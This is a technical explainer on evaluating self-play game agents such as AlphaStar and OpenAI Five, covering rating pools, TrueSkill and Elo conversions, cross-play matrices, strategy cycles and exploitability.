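# How AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and other self-play game systems were evaluated

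## The two systems and why self-play agents are hard to test

Self-play trains an agent, here a game-playing program, by having it play against current or past copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October blog post that announced the finished system of that name, traces the idea back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. AlphaGo and AlphaZero later showed how far such learning could go in Go, chess and shogi. Towards the end of the 2010s, DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, applying self-play to video games that professionals play for large prizes.

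Self-play gives an agent opponents of about its own strength throughout training, without anyone having to supply them. But the agent is hard to evaluate because these opponents come from the same training process, so even a long record of wins over them does not show how it would fare against a person or a program that learned the game another way. Both laboratories therefore added further tests, and interpreting them requires knowing some rules of the two games and how the agents learned.

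### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, usually played one against one in competition. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings and require different strategies to play and to face. Most professionals specialise in one race. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources for more buildings and an army, and loses when no buildings are left. There are no turns, so acting quickly helps. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, so they must send scouts, and the screen shows in detail only the part of the map where they have placed the camera. Online, Blizzard's matchmaking system, Battle.net, pairs players with similar ratings. A rating is a single number for each player, fitted to match results and used to predict who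 wins. Players call such a system a ladder.

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Each team defends a base containing a building called the ancient, and the game ends when one of the ancients is destroyed, typically after about 45 minutes. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Before play starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a draft. Some line-ups beat others, so a poor draft can greatly reduce a team's chance of winning. The full game had 117 heroes at the time of the project, but OpenAI Five could play only 17 of them, and the drafts in its matches were limited to those 17.

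### How the two agents learned

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five was trained in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by reinforcement learning. It played games and received a score for winning and for useful events such as collecting resources, and an algorithm adjusted its parameters to raise that score. It did not learn from human games.

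In 80% of the training games, the latest parameters played against themselves. In the other 20%, they played against older saved parameters, called checkpoints, and more often against those the current agent could not yet beat reliably. The older opponents were meant to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to defeat its immediate predecessor and loses the ability to handle anything else. OpenAI (2018) had described the same 80/20 split for an earlier version of the agent five days before the run began.

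During OpenAI Five's training, Valve kept releasing new versions of Dota 2 and the researchers kept changing the agent. In August 2018, for instance, they doubled the size of the network's memory layer. Instead of restarting training after each change, they transferred the old parameters to the new set-up by a procedure they called surgery, which they performed more than twenty times. This saved a great deal of computing, but it made checkpoints harder to compare. A checkpoint from July 2018 had a smaller network than the agent OpenAI switched off in April 2019 and had learned a somewhat different version of the game, so anyone comparing the two has to choose one version for both to play.

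To build AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained one network per race to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). These networks then improved by reinforcement learning inside a league, which consists of the learning agents and all the frozen checkpoints they have produced. Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

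Of the twelve agents, three were main agents, one for each race. They trained to beat everyone in the league, and DeepMind chose them to play humans. The other nine were exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents. Three main exploiters focused on the main agents, while six league exploiters searched for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. DeepMind compares exploiters to a StarCraft player's practice partners, who are useful because they expose flaws, even if they can't beat anyone else. Training penalised agents for drifting too far from the human-like play they started with, which kept human strategies in use.

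The results DeepMind presented in January 2019 came from an earlier, different AlphaStar system. According to DeepMind's post that month, *AlphaStar* (2019), the earlier league ran for 14 days, its agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and in the matches against professionals the agents could read the attributes of every visible unit without moving a camera.

For evaluation, the main difference between the projects is the opponents and match results that training produced. OpenAI Five developed as a single lineage, so its old opponents are all earlier versions of itself. AlphaStar's league contains agents that trained against different opponents for different purposes. Its matchmaking needed an up-to-date estimate of how every agent fared against every other, so training also produced a large table of results. Neither set of opponents is independent of the agent being tested,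 because that agent trained against them.

### Why a win over one's own past proves little

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, put the problem in a form that makes the hidden assumption visible. Let φ(v, w) measure how agent v does against agent w, for example as the probability that v wins minus one half. It is positive if v tends to win, and φ(w, v) is the same number with the sign reversed. A game is transitive if every agent has a strength f such that

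φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Each step of self-play looks for a new agent vₜ₊₁ that beats the current agent vₜ. In a transitive game, this is enough for progress. If vₜ₊₁ beats vₜ, vₜ beats vₜ₋₁, and so on back to the first agent, then vₜ₊₁ beats all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on this property, since it treats a win over the latest version as implying a win over every earlier one.

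Rock-paper-scissors breaks the assumption. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the row player's results are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first checkpoint of a self-play run always plays rock. Training then finds an agent that beats it by always playing paper. The next checkpoint plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock. Each new checkpoint wins every game against the previous one, but the fourth is the same agent as the first. A rating fitted only to games between neighbouring checkpoints would still rise at every step.

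Agents form a cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking of the three matches all the results. DeepMind describes an agent caught in a cycle as "chasing its tail". A related fault is forgetting, in which an agent loses to an older opponent that one of its earlier checkpoints could beat.

StarCraft is only partly like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other. General skill matters in StarCraft and Dota 2, where a player who wastes fewer resources does better against nearly everybody. But cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or lack information about each other, and Balduzzi and colleagues give StarCraft as an example. A StarCraft player has to commit resources to an army before knowing for certain what the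 opponent is building, and the designers have balanced the units so that each has something that beats it. A self-play agent in such a game can improve in general skill while also cycling through strategies, and its wins over the latest version could come from either.

Which of two agents does better can depend on the opponent, and this has been measured outside toy games as well. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) studies a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk to one another. In its head-to-head table, the main agent outperforms a rival bot, but the rival gets the higher score when both face the same third agent.

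Testing a new agent against all of its ancestors, and not just the last one, catches forgetting, but it cannot show how any of them would do against strategies the run has not produced. If a run has so far produced only rock players and paper players, paper wins every time and rock looks obsolete. But if a scissors player then appears, rock is the one agent that can beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that appears dominated may always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully seen yet, and that without further assumptions about the game, no number of matches among the known agents can rule this out.

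Vinyals and colleagues use a StarCraft example to show how a training run can miss a whole style of play. If an agent that fights well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. Good air play requires thousands of consecutive decisions that random variation is very unlikely to find. Every checkpoint of such a run might then be helpless against a competent air attack, and the full table of results between checkpoints would not reveal this weakness. This is one reason DeepMind used human games. OpenAI Five did not use them and relied on randomising parts of the game during training, including the heroes and the items they bought.

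### What a test can answer

Researchers test a self-play agent to learn three separate things: whether it is improving, whether someone who looks for a weakness can beat it, and how it compares with human players. The tests differ mainly in the opponent they use.

| Test | Opponent | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rating against a fixed pool | Frozen reference agents | Improvement |
| Cross-play matrix (win rate of each agent against each other agent) | The other checkpoints and agents of the run | Improvement, including forgetting |
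| Population metrics | A second set of agents, with each side choosing its best mixture | Improvement of a whole set of agents |
| Exploiters and held-out strategies | Agents that train to win against this one, or that follow a set strategy it never trained against | Weakness |
| Scheduled match | A few professionals | Comparison with humans |
| Anonymous ladder play | Many people, paired by rating, who do not know what they face | Comparison with humans |
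| Open public access | Anyone, with repeat games possible | Weakness, and to some extent comparison with humans |
| Adversaries trained after release | Programs that learn to beat the frozen agent | Weakness |

Two agents with the same average result can differ greatly in how easily a determined opponent can beat them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock and one who picks each option at random a third of the time both win as often as they lose on average against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. An opponent who studies them will beat the rock player every time but gain no advantage over the random one.

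The usual measure of this difference is exploitability. For a game with N players who all follow the policy π, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* defines it as

e(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ max vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π) ].

Here vᵢ(π) is what player i gets when everyone follows π. The maximum term is the most player i could get by switching to the best reply πᵢ* while the others keep following π. If two players always choose rock, each gets 0 but could get 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, neither can gain by switching, so the exploitability is 0.

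In a game as large as Dota 2, nobody can compute the best possible reply to an agent. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes approximating it by freezing the agent, training a second agent to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and recording both how much the second agent wins and how much training it needed. The second agent's winnings give only a lower bound on how exploitable the frozen agent is. If the second agent fails, the frozen agent may be hard to exploit, or the second agent may have been too weak or have stopped training too soon.

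Picking the most damaging opponent from an existing collection takes less compute than training a new one to exploit the agent, but it finds less of the agent's weakness. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared the two methods on a set of bots that play rock-paper-scissors many times in a row. On average, the most damaging bot in the set won about 75% of what a specially trained opponent could win. The game is small and the bots are varied, so the gap could well be wider in a large game.

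Researchers can also measure an agent's improvement by training a fresh opponent against each of several successive checkpoints. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. It trains a new learner against frozen copies of each chosen checkpoint and reports the learner's average reward per round. If that reward falls from one checkpoint to the next, the agent is getting harder to exploit, at least for that learning algorithm. This is stronger evidence of progress than more wins over the agent's earlier versions.

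Testing against people is difficult because people adapt. Vinyals and colleagues played AlphaStar on the ladder under an anonymous account so that opponents would treat it like any other player, and they state that such games do not directly measure how well it would resist exploitation under repeated play. Berner and colleagues similarly argue that a single match against champions does not prove that an agent broadly understands what the human community can come up with, so they opened theirs to the public. There is also no accepted standard for a fair real-time match between a person and a machine, and limiting an agent's speed or reducing the pool of heroes changes what the result means.

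The Diplomacy researchers treated performance among human players as the most important measure, but it could not show how those players might adapt to the agent. They therefore ran a separate experiment in which human experts repeatedly played one of the game's seven seats, with copies of the bot in the other six.

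## Rating checkpoints against a fixed pool of opponents

A self-play agent wins about half its games against its latest copy whether it is getting better, standing still or getting worse. To measure progress, researchers need opponents that do not change. OpenAI therefore kept a pool of frozen agents with known ratings, and new versions of OpenAI Five played against them throughout training. DeepMind rated AlphaStar's agents on a similar scale. Berner and colleagues call games against people the ultimate goal, but they also needed a measure they could compute automatically every few hours.

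### How results become a rating

OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, present it as a generalisation of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959. Both systems assume that each player has a skill s, a single number, and plays somewhat above or below it in any given game. The performance in a game follows a normal distribution centred on s with standard deviation β, and whoever performs better wins. The chance that player 1 beats player 2 is then

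P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · β) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Equal players each win half the time, and only the gap between the two skills matters. Most chess versions of Elo now use a logistic curve instead, which has the same S shape but approaches 0 and 1 more slowly.

After each game, Elo adjusts the two players' ratings so that the new ratings give the result a higher probability. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, and an upset changes the ratings much more than an expected win. TrueSkill adds a second number for each player, σ, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate of that player's skill. It also models draws, which occur when the two players' performances differ by less than a set margin.

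### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI first rated the pool by having the reference agents play many games against one another and using TrueSkill to fit a rating to each from the results. It then shifted the scale so that an agent acting at random had a rating of 0. OpenAI's hand-scripted bot, which can defeat beginners but not amateurs, rated around 105. OpenAI kept adding agents to the pool as OpenAI Five surpassed the existing ones, but the published results all use a single pool of 83. The ratings in this pool range from 0 for the random agent to 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. Most of the 83 are old checkpoints of OpenAI Five, and some at the lower end come from smaller experiments.

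During training, a dedicated set of computers repeatedly downloaded the newest parameters and rated them. Each version started with the final rating of the last version tested. Where possible, it played reference agents rated within 10 points of it, because the result of a very uneven game is nearly certain and so provides little information about the rating. After every game, TrueSkill updated the new version's rating but kept the reference agent's fixed. After 750 games, which took about two hours, the computers recorded the rating and moved on to the newest version. Training published new parameters roughly once a minute, so OpenAI rated only about one version in a hundred.

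Holding the reference ratings constant keeps the scale from drifting. Under ordinary Elo rules, each new agent that improved would take points from the old agents, whose ratings would fall even though their play had not changed.

### What a gap in points means

Berner and colleagues equate a gap of about 8.3 points with an 80% win rate and a gap of 10 points with 85%. Both conversions fit the normal curve above if the divisor √2 · β is about 9.9.

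The parameters they published give a different divisor. They set σ to 25/3 and β to half of σ, as Xbox Live did, so β is about 4.17 and the divisor is about 5.9. With that divisor, a gap of 8.3 points means a 92% win rate. They also set the probability of a draw to 2%, but allowing for draws changes the win rate by less than one percentage point.

OpenAI's conversion may have used a logistic curve. With the printed divisor of 5.9, a logistic curve gives 80.4% for 8.3 points and 84.5% for 10 points, which matches both stated figures. This remains a guess, because Berner and colleagues print no formula for the win rate.

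| Gap in points | Normal curve, printed parameters | Normal curve, divisor 9.9 | Logistic curve, printed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 92.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97.8% | 96.8% |

The stated 80% is a better starting point than the printed parameters for converting OpenAI Five's ratings into win rates. The calculations below use the normal curve with a divisor of 9.9.

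As an invented example, suppose a new version starts with a rating of 240 and plays 250 games against each of three reference agents, rated 235, 240 and 245. If 240 were its true rating, it should win about 69%, 50% and 31% of these games, or 375 in total. It actually wins 198, 155 and 105, or 458 in total. The rating that best fits these results is 243, at which the curve predicts 79%, 62% and 42%. The next version starts from 243.

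With 750 games, chance alone leaves an error of about half a point in a rating, but ratings varied by about 2 points when Berner and colleagues ran the same small experiment four times with identical settings. A lead of a point or two for one run over another therefore means little. Small improvements within a run are also hard to see. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unmodified self, a gain of only 1.2 points.

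### What OpenAI found with it

The clearest problem to appear in the rating involved Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the project, using the final version of the game and the final network. Rerun could buy every item from the start, including Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. As the agents began to use Rapier, their rating against the reference agents and their reward per game both fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with Rapier banned, the rating kept rising.

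OpenAI had added Rapier to the original run in November 2018 without seeing this effect. Berner and colleagues suspect the difference comes from team spirit, a setting that controls how much of its reward each hero shares with its teammates. By the time OpenAI added Rapier to the original run, the heroes shared all their rewards equally. The heroes in Rerun started out sharing only 30%, so an item that could suddenly change hands may have made each hero's reward too erratic to learn from.

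The loss of skill was visible because the frozen opponents had not changed. A win rate against the latest copy would not have revealed it, since both sides were picking up the same bad habit. But a falling rating does not show its cause, so OpenAI still had to connect it with Rapier and rerun the experiment without the item.

OpenAI also used the rating to check whether changes to the agent during the main run lowered its skill. One change gave the network control of buyback, which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back at once. A script had handled buyback until then, and when OpenAI switched control over all at once, the network used it worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everybody used buyback badly, and its overall skill dropped significantly. OpenAI fixed this by using the new action in 0% of training games at first and gradually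 raising the share to 100%. If the rating fell along the way, the team went back and tried again more slowly. When OpenAI doubled the size of the memory layer, it filled the new connections with random values, choosing the largest values that did not noticeably lower the rating.

The fixed scale also let researchers compare experiments by how long each took to reach the same rating. Berner and colleagues trained one agent on wins and losses alone, without the extra rewards for things like gold and kills. It reached 155, well above the scripted bot, but learned much more slowly than the standard agent. To measure the benefit of larger training batches, they divided the number of versions a baseline needed to reach a given rating, such as 175, by the number the experiment needed. These comparisons are the safest use of the rating because both agents train on the same game and face the same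 opponents.

### Why old agents look weaker than they were

Ratings are less reliable for comparing agents trained months apart. For the published ratings, every agent played on version 7.21d of Dota 2, the last one the project used. OpenAI updated the code of older agents so they could run on it, but these agents had never trained with its new items, its balance changes or, for the oldest ones, some of its heroes. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the ratings of newer agents, which trained on the version used for the test.

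The distortion probably affects the shape of the published curve. The rating starts to climb faster at about the point in December 2018 when OpenAI gave the network control of buyback and, six days later, moved to Dota 2 version 7.20. Berner and colleagues believe that the version change contributed to this. If so, some of the apparent acceleration comes from testing the earlier agents on a version they had not trained on, rather than from faster learning. Berner and colleagues don't estimate how many rating points are involved. They could have done so by having the same pair of agents also play on the older version, where the older agent would have the advantage.

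Surgery, OpenAI's procedure for moving old parameters into a changed network, could add to the inflation. Berner and colleagues warn that if surgery fails to preserve a frozen agent's behaviour exactly, the agent will play worse permanently, and exact preservation was not always possible. Their warning concerns the old opponents used in training, but it applies equally to reference agents that went through surgery.

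Neither effect matters much when comparing two versions a few hours apart, because they trained on almost the same game. The rating is therefore good for catching problems during training, but it is a poor measure of how much OpenAI Five improved over a longer period, such as between the summer of 2018 and the spring of 2019.

### Would the ratings have predicted Rerun's wins?

Rerun used about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI Five needed, and by the end it won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. This result can be used to check the ratings, because a model that gives each agent a single number should predict how often one agent beats another.

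A win rate of 98% corresponds to a gap of about 20 points. If the final OpenAI Five stood at 254, the rating of the version that had beaten the champions nine days before training ended, Rerun should have finished near 274. Berner and colleagues list Rerun's rating at several stages:

| Day of training | Rating |
|---|---|
| 13 | 210 |
| 20 | 232 |
| 33 | 245 |
| 42 | 258 |

At 258, Rerun was only 4 points ahead, and the curve predicts that it would win about 66% of the games. Whether it could have gained another 16 points depends on how long it kept training, and the published dates conflict. Berner and colleagues give the end of the run as both 12 June and 12 July 2019, but only July fits a run that started on 18 May and was still going on day 42. If Rerun kept gaining 1 to 1.4 points a day, as it had in the preceding weeks, it would have reached 271 to 277 by 12 July. Its predicted win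 rate would then be 96% to 99%, which agrees well with the result.

But the latest version of Rerun that the paper mentions is number 56,000, and at the usual pace training would have reached it only about two days after Rerun was rated 258. If the run stopped there, its rating would have been around 260 and its predicted win rate about 73%, far below its actual win rate. So the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the rating predicted Rerun's win rate accurately.

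An agent at 274 would also have been beyond the range where the rating works best. The strongest reference agent stood at 254, so Rerun would have had no opponent within 10 points once it passed 264. Its rating would then have depended on a few losses and the assumed shape of the curve. For instance, a 98% win rate means a gap of 23 points with the logistic curve, instead of 20.

Rerun, which had the same design and much less training, almost always beat the version of OpenAI Five that had defeated the world champions. That version's rating of 254 was therefore not close to a ceiling.

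### AlphaStar's internal Elo

Vinyals and colleagues used Elo ratings for AlphaStar on two different scales. In the main training run, they rated every player in the league against all the others and against StarCraft II's built-in Elite bot, whose rating they set to 0. For smaller experiments that removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they rated agents against a fixed set of test agents and set a bot that never acts to 0. The Elite bot has a rating of 603 on this second scale. Both scales differ from the MMR that Battle.net assigned when AlphaStar played people.

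The Elite bot gives the league's scale a rough link to human play. DeepMind (2019) put it at around gold level for a human player, the third lowest of Battle.net's seven leagues. The bot is too weak to help much in measuring agents at the top of the scale. Strong agents beat it nearly every time, so their position relative to it depends on a chain of results between agents of intermediate strength.

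Comparing ratings from the smaller experiments shows which parts of the training mattered, without converting the ratings into win rates. Vinyals and colleagues estimated each rating from 11,000 full games. On the scale used for these experiments, an agent trained without any human data reached only 149, below the game's very easy bot at 418. Imitating human games alone brought the rating to 936, and reinforcement learning with all the uses of human data raised it to 1,540.

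Converting the gaps is trickier. The usual Elo formula is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400)),

which gives a player with a lead of 400 points a 91% chance of winning. The accepted manuscript of the AlphaStar paper prints the same formula with e, about 2.718, in place of 10, and the chance drops to 73%. It adds that the result is approximately Φ((r₁ − r₂)/400), but that expression gives 84%.

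One match-up suggests that the ratings follow the usual base-10 formula. The imitation agent is rated 333 points above the Elite bot, which corresponds to a win rate of 87% with base 10, 70% with base e and 80% with the normal curve. Vinyals and colleagues report that their imitation agent beat the Elite bot in 87% of games before a final round of tuning and in 96% after it. This matches base 10 if the untuned agent is the one rated at 936, but a single pair is thin evidence. It is worth checking the formula in the version *Nature* published before converting any other gap into a win rate.

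In the main run, the ratings of the main agents rose steadily for all three races over the 44 days, while the main exploiters' ratings fell. Vinyals and colleagues see the fall as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. OpenAI had no comparable evidence, because its pool contained no agents trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five.

### Cycles and the limits of a single number

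A rating cannot represent a cycle. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, all three end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest every time. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states that Elo has no predictive power in such games.

Ratings can predict the wrong win rate even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games and B beats C in 80%. On OpenAI's scale each gap is 8.3 points, so A should beat C about 95% of the time. If A wins only 85%, the ratings still order the three correctly but overestimate A's win rate against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes this pattern in its subtitle, which calls real-world games transitive but not additive. Additivity matters for OpenAI Five because its scale from 0 to 254 consists of about thirty such 80% steps. Agents at the top never play agents at the bottom for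 rating purposes, so the total depends on the steps adding up.

A cycle also makes the rating depend on who is in the pool. In a pool with one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, all three break even. Adding a second rock player gives paper the best average result and scissors the worst, while rock still breaks even. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites earlier work in which different rating systems gave vastly different results on the same match data when cycles were present. A pool like OpenAI's, made up mainly of checkpoints from one run, may contain many agents with the same weakness, and an agent that exploits it would gain points from each of them.

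With the full table of results, researchers can measure how much a rating leaves out. They first convert the table into a form in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* notes that the table then splits in only one way into the transitive and cyclic parts that Balduzzi and colleagues described. *On the Limitations of Elo* describes a method called m-Elo, which keeps the ratings and adds terms to represent the cycles. Berner and colleagues report ratings for OpenAI Five but no table of results between the reference agents, so outsiders cannot measure how much those ratings leave out.

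Because OpenAI chose opponents rated within 10 points of the version being tested, its ratings could miss forgetting. Suppose a version rated 240 had lost the ability to defend against an early attack that a version rated 200 used. The rating curve predicts that the newer version would almost always win, so the evaluation computers would not pair them, and the rating would stay at 240. Training might still pair them, since a fifth of its games were against older versions, but those games did not count towards the rating.

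## Cross-play between checkpoints: forgetting, regression and cycles

A cross-play matrix can reveal forgetting that OpenAI's rating could miss, because every frozen agent plays every other, however far apart their ratings are. The win rate for each pair shows which old opponents a newer agent does poorly against.

### Building and reading a matrix

To build a cross-play matrix, researchers save checkpoints at regular intervals and have each pair play a fixed number of games with learning turned off. The cell in row i and column j gives agent i's win rate against agent j, with a draw usually counting as half a win. The cell for j against i is 100% minus that value, so each pair needs only one set of games. An agent scores 50% against its own copy.

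The checkpoints usually run from oldest to newest along both edges, and colour shows the win rate. If the agent has improved steadily, each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, and the cells below the diagonal form a triangle whose colour deepens towards the oldest opponents. A pale patch inside the triangle indicates forgetting, where some later checkpoints struggle against certain old opponents but still beat the ones in between. A row that is pale all the way across indicates regression, meaning the checkpoint has become worse against nearly every opponent. A cycle is harder to see because its three cells may lie far apart, but a program can find cycles by checking every group of three agents.

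Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, built a matrix of this kind for agents that play simulated badminton. It covers 30 checkpoints from one training run, saved every 200,000 steps. The agent trained almost entirely against recent checkpoints for the first 3 million steps, then against a wider choice of past opponents. Ding interprets patches away from the matrix's diagonal as style-dependent match-ups and possible cycles. Ding is right to be cautious, since each cell rests on 200 rallies and has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

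Some researchers compute only the last row. For example, *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) tests simulated robots that wrestle and box. In each of three runs, the final agent played 1,000 games against each earlier checkpoint, and its wins and draws together came to more than 50% against every checkpoint. That threshold is easy to pass when draws are common. An agent that won 20% of its games, drew 35% and lost 45% would pass it despite losing more than twice as often as it won. The last row also can't show whether the agent forgot something halfway through training and later relearned it.

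### Four checkpoints with a hidden weakness

Suppose a run saves four checkpoints, C1 to C4, and cross-play gives these invented win rates for the row agent:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 65% |
| C2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| C3 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C4 | 35% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

Each checkpoint beats the one before it in 70% of games, so a graph of the latest agent's win rate against its predecessor shows steady progress. But C4 wins only 35% of its games against C1, whereas multiplying the 7 to 3 odds over three steps would predict 93%.

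One way to catch this is to take each checkpoint's lowest win rate against any earlier one, called its minimum win rate against the past:

| Checkpoint | Against its predecessor | Average against the past | Minimum against the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C3 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| C4 | 70% | 55% | 35% |

The average also drops here, but only because the history is short. If C4 had 99 ancestors and won 90% of its games against 98 of them and 35% against the other, its average would be above 89% and its minimum would still be 35%.

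The matrix also contains two cycles. C4 beats C3, C3 beats C1 and C1 beats C4, and the same happens with C2 in place of C3.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports a case in which self-play win rate failed to measure progress. In one version of the training set-up, the agent's win rate in self-play stayed near 50% while its win rate in tests outside self-play fell to 21.6%. In a later version, which mixed other opponents into training, the two win rates were moderately correlated across ten runs (r = 0.47).

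The minimum win rate has its own bias, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. If an agent's true win rate were 60% against each of 100 old checkpoints, and it played 160 games against each, its lowest measured win rate would be about 50% on average. Researchers can correct for this by playing new games against the checkpoint with the lowest measured win rate before concluding that the agent has forgotten anything.

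### What a matrix costs

A matrix of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the work. AlphaStar's league of about 900 players has about 405,000 pairs. Vinyals and colleagues played 160 games per pairing when they tested the main agents against held-out strategies. For equal players, that gives a standard error in the win rate of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160), or about 4 percentage points. Playing 160 games for every pair in the league would take nearly 65 million games. At about ten minutes each, that is more than 1,200 years of play at normal speed, and halving the error would take four times as many games.

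DeepMind could fill a large matrix because it was already running 16,000 games at once for each of the twelve learning agents. A coordinating program kept a running estimate of every win rate, and separate machines, called evaluators, played extra games to improve the estimates. Training games always involve an agent that is still learning, so they can't show how two frozen players fare against each other. Once a matrix exists, updating it takes fewer games, since a 901st player would need only 900 new pairings.

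Smaller projects save fewer checkpoints. Ding's 30 checkpoints form 435 pairs, for a total of 87,000 rallies. But cross-play does not detect a weakness that appears and disappears between two saved checkpoints.

Playing too few games per pair also creates false cycles. If three equally strong players meet once each and there are no draws, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. This makes the cycles in *Who is a Better Player* (2025) hard to interpret. Its 20 players, including language models, met in five board games, and each pair played one game per tournament over three tournaments. The paper lists 93 cycles for Gomoku, 79 each for Reversi and noughts and crosses, and 8 for chess. Some of these surely come from chance. Counting a win only when an agent takes at least 70% of the games avoids most of this problem, since two equal players would almost never produce such a result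 over 160 games.

### Separating strength from cycles

The split of a game into transitive and cyclic parts, which Balduzzi and colleagues proved always exists, is easy to compute for a matrix. First subtract 50 points from each win rate, so that positive numbers are wins. Each agent's rating is then the average of its row:

rᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

The transitive part of a cell is the difference in ratings, rᵢ − rⱼ, and the cyclic part is what remains. Each row of the cyclic part sums to zero, so an agent's extra wins against some opponents cancel its extra losses against others.

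For the four checkpoints above, the ratings are −8.75 for C1, −2.5 for C2, +7.5 for C3 and +3.75 for C4. C4's row splits as follows, in percentage points above or below 50%:

| C4 against | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −15 | +12.5 | −27.5 |
| C2 | +10 | +6.25 | +3.75 |
| C3 | +20 | −3.75 | +23.75 |

C3 ends up rated higher than C4, even though C4 wins 70% of their games. About three quarters of the variation in the whole matrix, measured by the sum of squares, is cyclic.

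Balduzzi and colleagues also define a quantity called curl, which tests any three agents directly:

curl(u, v, w) = φ(u, v) + φ(v, w) − φ(u, w).

It is zero for every trio in a transitive game. For C4, C3 and C1 it is 20 + 30 + 15 = 65. For C3, C2 and C1 it is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. Those three don't form a cycle, but the result is not zero because their win rates do not add up exactly.

Part of that 10 comes from the choice of scale. Balduzzi and colleagues allow two ways to convert win rates, subtracting one half or taking the logarithm of the odds. Three agents that fit the Elo model perfectly, with win rates of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, have a curl of 5.5 points on the first scale and zero on the second, so anyone who reports how cyclic a game is has to state the scale. The result also depends on the population, since each rating is an average over the agents in the matrix.

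If much of a game is cyclic, the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best one to keep. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) goes further, calling the last checkpoint of self-play in a zero-sum game the worst thing the run produced. Its example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If each player always makes the best reply to the other's average past behaviour, play never settles on one choice, but the overall proportions approach half heads and half tails. The average is hard to exploit, but anyone who knows a player's latest move can beat that move. This argument is strongest for games in which good play has to be unpredictable. How far it applies to a particular StarCraft or Dota 2 agent depends on how cyclic its results are, and there is some evidence on this for AlphaStar.

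### AlphaStar's cycles

Vinyals and colleagues show the cross-play matrix for the league's Protoss players, arranged by type of agent, and give cycle counts for all three races together. They count three players as a cycle only if each wins at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 cycles involve at least one exploiter, and about 200 involve only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat exploiters and older main agents.

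The raw counts exaggerate the difference, since most groups of three contain an exploiter. A league of 900 players has about 121 million groups of three, so roughly one in 40 of the groups with an exploiter forms a cycle. The rate for main agents depends on how many main-agent checkpoints there were. It would be about one in 22,000 if they made up a third of the league, and about one in 800 if there were only 100 of them. In either case, cycles are much rarer among main agents.

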